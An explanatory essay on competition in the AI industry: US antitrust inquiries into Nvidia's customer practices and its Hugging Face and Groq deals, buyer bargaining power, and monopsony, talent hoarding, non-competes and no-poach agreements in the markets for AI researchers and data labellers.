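US law forbids gaining or keeping a monopoly by excluding competitors, and it forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. It does not forbid simply having a monopoly or charging a high price. The Justice Department is conducting three inquiries into Nvidia, none of which had produced a public finding of wrongdoing by the end of October 2026.

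The broadest investigation concerns how Nvidia treats its customers. *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026) described it as years-long and ongoing. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that officials were concerned that Nvidia made it harder to switch suppliers and penalised buyers who did not use its chips exclusively. Nvidia said it wins on merit.

Nvidia's alleged penalties for customers who buy from rivals would matter most during a shortage. Suppose a customer needs 100 chips and wants to buy 20 of them from AMD. If Nvidia responds by delivering the other 80 late, and the delay costs the customer $10 per chip, the customer loses $800. AMD would have to charge $40 less for each of its 20 chips to make up for that. A rival with an equally good and cheaper product could therefore fail to win even a small order. Delivery records might settle whether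 this happens by showing whether customers who tried a rival waited longer than similar customers who did not.

A newer review covers Nvidia's September 2026 agreement to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share and test AI models, for almost $13 billion. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face*, which drew on a Reuters report, the Justice Department has asked how the deal could affect Nvidia's competitors. The worry is that Nvidia would control a distribution channel its competitors rely on. It could, for example, make its own chips the default for running a model, or be slow to support AMD's. Nvidia would have some reason not to, because developers can host models elsewhere and might leave a site that favoured one chipmaker. Because this is a merger review, officials have to predict what Nvidia would do and don't need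 to show that it has already done harm.

The third inquiry is about Nvidia's deal with Groq, which may or may not count as a merger. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a designer of chips for inference (running models that have already been trained), and hired several of its executives, including its founder, Jonathan Ross. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, summarised a *New York Times* report that the Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid antitrust review. Companies have to report large mergers to regulators, who can try to block them, but they generally don't have to report hiring people or taking a non-exclusive licence.

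The possible harm is the loss of a future competitor. Groq still exists and can license its technology to others, but it may not be able to compete as it did before without the people who left. Stanciuc notes that enforcers would have to argue that the arrangement worked as a merger even though control of Groq never changed hands. Nvidia's balance sheet listed what it still owed under the licence as "accrued purchase consideration", $3.9 billion in January 2026 and just under $1 billion in July, though that label doesn't settle whether the deal was legally a merger. The department could seek fines, but Stanciuc thinks it is unlikely to unwind the deal. Nvidia's spokesperson said the deal showed the American system promoting innovation and rewarding entrepreneurs, which doesn't explain why Nvidia structured it as it did.

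### When the buyers are powerful too

In the earlier examples, the monopolist sets a price and many small buyers either accept it or don't buy. Nvidia may sell to a university this way, but a company that buys billions of dollars' worth of chips negotiates. If a chip costs 20 to make and is worth 100 to the customer, we can only conclude from theory that the price will be between 20 and 100, as with the wage of someone whose skill is rare.

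Each side's alternatives narrow the range of possible prices. If the customer could design its own chip and come out 50 ahead, it will pay Nvidia no more than 50. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that two equally placed bargainers would split the remaining gain equally, which here gives a price of 35. But if another customer would pay Nvidia 60 for the same chip, Nvidia will refuse 35, and the first customer will have to use its own design. A shortage reduces the bargaining power of even the largest buyers, because Nvidia can sell to someone else.

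Public figures only partly show how large those buyers are. Fortune (2025) reported that two unnamed customers supplied 39 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2025, the larger supplying 23 per cent. A year later, a single direct customer accounted for 16 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales*. But Nvidia's *Segment Information* explains that direct customers include distributors and manufacturers that assemble servers for others, so the company negotiating the price may not be the one counted in the accounts.

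A better guide to Nvidia's market power is how spending differs between the biggest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, and its other data-centre customers. In the October 2026 quarter, hyperscalers spent $60.1 billion and the others $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Hyperscalers' spending had risen by about 70 per cent in a year, while the others' had nearly tripled. This is consistent with hyperscalers being able to turn to their own chips when smaller customers can't, but the smaller companies may simply have been growing faster. The prices each group pays for the same system would be much stronger evidence, but Nvidia does not publish them.

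Nvidia may make its largest concessions outside its chip prices. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for a data-centre site in Ohio that OpenAI will use. In return, the site will host only Nvidia's equipment, with limited exceptions. Nvidia has also promised to rent computing capacity from smaller cloud companies if they can't find other customers for it. These promises are worth a lot to the buyers, but gross margin doesn't count them as a cost of making chips. AMD offered OpenAI warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares in their 2025 agreement. When two sellers offer this much to win the same customer, the customer has some bargaining power. But the Ohio agreement also closes most of a very large site to AMD for years, so an antitrust lawyer could read it as either competition for OpenAI's business or exclusion of a rival.

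Other customers are paying Nvidia early, which buyers with more bargaining power than their supplier don't usually do. Nvidia received $15.6 billion in customer advances in the first half of fiscal 2027, about double the amount a year before.

Nvidia is also a giant customer, and in principle it could hold down what it pays for memory and manufacturing. But a monopsonist does this by buying less, and Nvidia more than tripled its supply commitments in six months. Its suppliers are also few and large, and lately they seem to be benefiting from the shortage. DIGITIMES, the trade paper that published Hess's article, reported that Samsung, one of the main memory makers, had a record quarter because prices rose, not because it sold more chips. Nvidia, meanwhile, expects its gross margin to fall to 71 or 72 per cent in the quarter to January 2027.

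Shilov reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028. If Nvidia raises prices and the hyperscalers keep buying as much as before, their own chips are probably not yet good or plentiful enough to give them much bargaining power. If they cut their orders, Nvidia will find out how many of the customers now waiting will pay the new price.

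## Whether AI companies have monopsony power over researchers

Most companies can't afford the computing power needed to train the largest models, so a researcher who wants to work on them has few possible employers. Those employers pay very large sums and still lose people, which suggests they have less monopsony power than their small number would imply. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* says that Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported that several of Meta's expensive recruits soon left, some of them for OpenAI. Thinking Machines, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, lost four of its co-founders within a year.

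High pay doesn't rule out monopsony power, because the markdown is the gap between a worker's wage and the value the worker adds. Suppose a researcher raises the sales of a lab with $25 billion of annual revenue by 1 per cent, or $250 million a year. Even after the cost of serving the extra customers, a lab paying the researcher $30 million could keep most of the gain. By this measure, the researcher may be more underpaid than a cleaner whose wage is close to the value they add.

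### Why a few researchers earn so much

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough estimates of annual pay: around $50,000 for a postdoc, around $1 million for most researchers at frontier labs and over $30 million for the stars. It explains the gap with the economist Sherwin Rosen's "superstar effect", in which small differences in ability produce large differences in pay. This happens when one person's work reaches a huge market and several slightly worse people can't replace the best one.

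Suppose a lab can run only ten large experiments at a time. A star might get useful insights from three of them and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much if they all find the same two insights. The star therefore adds one insight, which may be very valuable because the lab can build it into a model with almost a billion users.

The superstar effect explains how much a researcher might be worth to a lab, but the researcher's pay also depends on how much other labs would bid. If someone would add $250 million in value at one lab and $100 million at the next best, the first lab has to offer only a little over $100 million. A new bidder that would gain $200 million from hiring the same person would roughly double the pay. A company without much computing power can't make a serious bid for someone whose talent is choosing which huge experiments to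 run. The concentration of computing power could therefore hold down even nine-figure pay, though competition between two labs is enough to bring pay close to the researcher's full value if the researcher is worth about the same to both.

Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* quotes Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, calling pay of $100 million over four years "actually pretty cheap compared to the value created for the business". Taken literally, this describes a markdown, but a researcher's pay should be compared with how much worse the lab would do with the best available replacement. Labs that think they are in a race may also overestimate what a star is worth, and so could be paying too much.

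Universities put little pressure on companies to raise their offers to top researchers. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, which linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census employment records, found that the top 1 per cent of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics. That gap has grown fivefold since 2001. It could have grown because companies compete harder for these people or because their work has become more valuable, so we can't infer the markdown from it.

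### How readily researchers leave

Since nobody can observe how much a researcher adds, departures may be better evidence of monopsony power. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports results from Zeki Data, a British data company that tracked 20,900 research and engineering staff at 10 companies. Of those who had left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic hired 22 for each one who left in 2025.

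These ratios are a poor measure of loyalty because they depend on how fast a company is growing. A lab of 1,000 people that loses 100 a year has a ratio of 12 if it hires 1,200 and 2 if it hires 200, although its staff are equally likely to leave in both cases. By Zeki's count, Anthropic's research and engineering staff grew by about 152 per cent a year and DeepMind's by 27 per cent.

Even an exact departure rate would not give the elasticity of labour supply. A lab could lose a fifth of its researchers each year for reasons unrelated to money and still cut pay slightly without losing many more. A better test would compare departures from the teams that Meta tried to recruit with departures from other teams at the same labs.

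Evidence from the wider AI job market suggests that firms do compete for workers. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the network of job moves between firms from 2010 to 2022. The top tenth of firms increased their share of AI hires from 56 to 73 per cent, but the firms at the centre of the network changed often. In the United States, about 73 per cent of central firms stayed there from one year to the next, compared with 91 per cent in the network for other jobs. Some of that difference may be noise, because there are fewer AI moves and a handful of hires can change a firm's rank. The data also include banks and retailers and stop before the recent bidding wars, so they are only indirect evidence about frontier labs.

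Researchers told Axios that they also care about computing power, influence over what gets built and the freedom to pursue their own technical approach. These preferences lead some people to give up very well-paid jobs, but they also let a lab with an attractive mission pay less than its rivals. DeepMind may have had this advantage when it was known for open-ended science. Some former staff told Nolan that its shift towards commercial products had made it less appealing. A lab that becomes less appealing has to pay more or accept more departures.

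Secrecy may give employers power over less famous researchers, because publishing a paper shows other employers what a researcher can do. *Reveal or Conceal?* (Alice Wu, 2023) found that computer scientists with PhDs who had a new conference paper changed employers more often than similar co-workers. DeepMind has introduced a six-month embargo on some generative-AI papers to stop competitors benefiting from its research. The delay could make it harder for junior researchers to move, though it would matter less to someone as well known as John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize at DeepMind and later moved to Anthropic.

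### Hiring people to keep them from rivals

A textbook monopsonist hires fewer people and pays them less than it would in a competitive market. Some critics accuse big AI companies of the opposite, talent hoarding, which means hiring or keeping people so that rivals can't have them. Hoarding benefits the researchers but harms customers, who lose the products that a competitor might have built, so it is a way of excluding rivals from the market for AI products rather than a use of monopsony power.

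Shaolong Wu of Harvard Business School and Zefan Qian of Georgetown make this argument in a working paper, "Talent Hoarding and Upstream Innovation". In their model, top researchers are so scarce that each one a dominant firm employs but leaves idle is one a challenger can't hire. This protects the firm's existing profits, but society loses the discoveries those researchers would have made. For evidence, Wu and Qian used a Supreme Court ruling that weakened patent protection for one group of software firms. Those firms then retained more skilled employees, which the paper interprets as hoarding. It recommends limits on garden leave (paid time off before joining a rival) and pressure on companies to keep frontier researchers "actively deployed".

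The International Center for Law and Economics, a think tank usually sceptical of antitrust intervention, replied in *Gotta Catch ’Em All?* on Truth on the Market. It argues that the data show only that some firms kept more skilled staff. It says the idle researchers, excluded rivals and lost innovations come from assumptions in the model, and that the same behaviour could be good management.

The ruling is hard to treat as a clean test of hoarding, because a company that can't patent an invention has to rely on secrecy, and its employees know the secrets. Retaining those employees protects the company's own work even if no rival is short of researchers. To tell whether a company kept staff to protect its secrets or to deprive rivals of them, one would need to know what work the staff did.

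Akcigit and Goldschlag (2023) come closer to that with employment records for more than 760,000 US inventors. Inventors hired by large established firms earned about 13 per cent more than those hired by young firms, but their innovative output fell by 6 to 11 per cent. We would expect this pattern if large firms were hoarding inventors, but the lower output could also reflect more bureaucracy or more useful work that never leads to a patent.

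*Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* (Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti, 2025) models two opposing motives. An established firm wants to keep researchers' wages low to limit its own costs, but it also wants to raise them to increase start-ups' costs. The model doesn't require the firm to leave any of the researchers it hires idle.

The earlier example of a lone employer shows how the motives interact. Each worker adds 100 to revenue and attracting L workers takes a wage of 20 + L, so the employer hires 40 people at 60. If each extra hire also protects 120 of its existing profit by weakening a possible start-up, the employer expands until marginal expenditure, 20 + 2L, reaches 220 (100 + 120). It then hires 100 people at 120 each, which is more than they add to revenue. If each hire protected only 80, it would employ 80 people at 100, the same as a competitive market, so its pay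 would look normal.

Competition between established labs weakens both motives. If four labs each chose how many of these workers to hire and shared the 120 of protection equally, the wage would be 108. Each lab would have less power to hold wages down, but it would also pay the full cost of a hire that partly protects the other three.

Fernández-Villaverde and his co-authors find that defensive hiring tends to prevail when innovations are small, start-ups are inefficient at research and entry is expensive. Entering frontier AI is expensive, but a single breakthrough can be large. They also find that, across US industries, more research spending by established firms predicted fewer new firms and slower productivity growth, especially where the supply of researchers responds least to pay. This economy-wide correlation doesn't show that any AI lab is hoarding researchers.

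The usual remedy for monopsony is to encourage the dominant employer to hire more, for example with a subsidy. But in the model of Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, defensive hiring is a stronger force than monopsony, so they suggest taxing established firms and subsidising entrants.

### What makes it harder to move

A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a competitor for some time after leaving. DeepMind has reportedly used such clauses with six months of paid garden leave, and a year for some senior researchers, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*. "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" one former employee asked. If a researcher is worth 100 to a rival today but 60 after a year away from a fast-moving field, the current employer only has to beat an offer of 60 to keep them.

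Garden leave is weaker evidence of hoarding than stories of people paid to do nothing suggest. It also protects real secrets, and the researcher has already resigned and will eventually join the rival. The State of AI points out that such restrictions depend on local law and that California doesn't enforce non-competes, so they probably bind DeepMind's London staff more than researchers in San Francisco. The economists Gottfries and Jarosch estimate that banning non-competes would raise US wages by about 0.9 per cent overall. The effect could be much larger for people whose knowledge goes out of date in months.

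Unvested shares discourage employees from leaving, in California as elsewhere, because employees who leave too soon lose them. Someone with $40 million of shares that vest evenly over four years gives up $30 million by leaving after one. A rival can make up that loss, but doing so adds $30 million to the cost of hiring them. Mondaq's *Why the AI Race Hinges on Elite Talent* describes companies lengthening vesting periods and restarting them for key staff. Researchers may still have gained from the arrangement if labs competed to offer them the shares.

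In an acquihire, one company hires another's staff, and often licenses its technology, without buying the company. *Rethinking Asset Acquisitions* (Fridman, 2026) opens with the example of Inflection AI, which had raised over $1.5 billion and employed more than seventy people to build a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Nvidia's deal with Groq had a similar structure.

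An acquihire may add to monopsony power by removing an employer that would have bid for researchers later, even though it can make the acquired employees rich. An article in ProMarket argues that a frontier start-up's team is itself the competitor, and that antitrust analysis is wrong to treat it as just another input. *Startup Acquisitions* (2023) models companies that hoard talent this way and predicts that they will hire and fire more sharply as the economy rises and falls. This suggests checking, for any particular deal, whether the buyer still has work for the team once the rival bidder is gone.

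### Agreements not to recruit

Employers can gain monopsony power by agreeing not to compete for staff. In 2010 the US Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements not to cold-call one another's employees, and the companies settled. IP CloseUp's *Employment at Leading Companies is a Threat to Inventors and Innovation* (2023) recalls a related class action, in which workers alleged that Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe had avoided hiring each other's staff between 2005 and 2009 and that this had lowered workers' pay. The four companies later settled for $415 million. Without cold calls, well-paid engineers who aren't looking for a job may have no way to learn what a rival would pay.

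In 1926, the US Supreme Court condemned a shipowners' agreement to limit seamen's wages (Hovenkamp, 2026, *Antitrust and Worker Welfare*). But US authorities rarely enforced antitrust law in labour markets until recently, according to *Antitrust Enforcement in Labor Markets* (Prager, 2025).

An agreement among all the labs to hold down pay would be powerful because researchers can change employers much more easily than they can change fields. Fernández-Villaverde and his co-authors estimate that when the value of patents in a field rises by 1 per cent, only 0.14 per cent more inventors enter it. If every employer in a field joined a cartel, and the supply of workers responded that weakly to pay, a worker would earn about 12 per cent of the value they add. That is an extreme case, since patent values are only a rough proxy for pay and each member could gain by secretly breaking the agreement.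 Current turnover suggests that no such agreement is holding among the frontier labs.

### People who label and rate data

AI companies also depend on people who label images, rate answers and write test questions, often through contractors or online platforms. The textbook monopsony model seems to fit these workers better than it fits researchers. As the model assumes, the buyer usually sets one rate for a task instead of negotiating with each person. Few of these workers are hard to replace, and none can get buyers to bid against each other. But many can work from anywhere and sign up with several platforms, which should limit how far any one buyer can push down pay.

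The best evidence suggests that the risk of losing workers limits buyers less than one would expect. In *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, Dube, Jacobs, Naidu and Suri (2020) studied Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where companies post small paid tasks, including data labelling. A large set of posted tasks and five experiments that had varied pay at random both gave a labour supply elasticity of around 0.1, so a buyer that cut its rate by 10 per cent would lose only about 1 per cent of its workers. A buyer that fully exploited this would pay about 9 per cent of what the work was worth to it. Many buyers probably don't, because they choose a round number or care about their reputation. The study also covers only short tasks from before the current AI boom.

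Data work has also become more varied. *No Last Mile* (2026), a theoretical paper on the market for human training data, predicts that pay will vary more as developers move to harder tasks, with the highest rates going to complex work that few people can do. A doctor who writes difficult medical questions can go back to treating patients if pay falls, but someone who draws boxes around cars in images may have only other labelling jobs to turn to.
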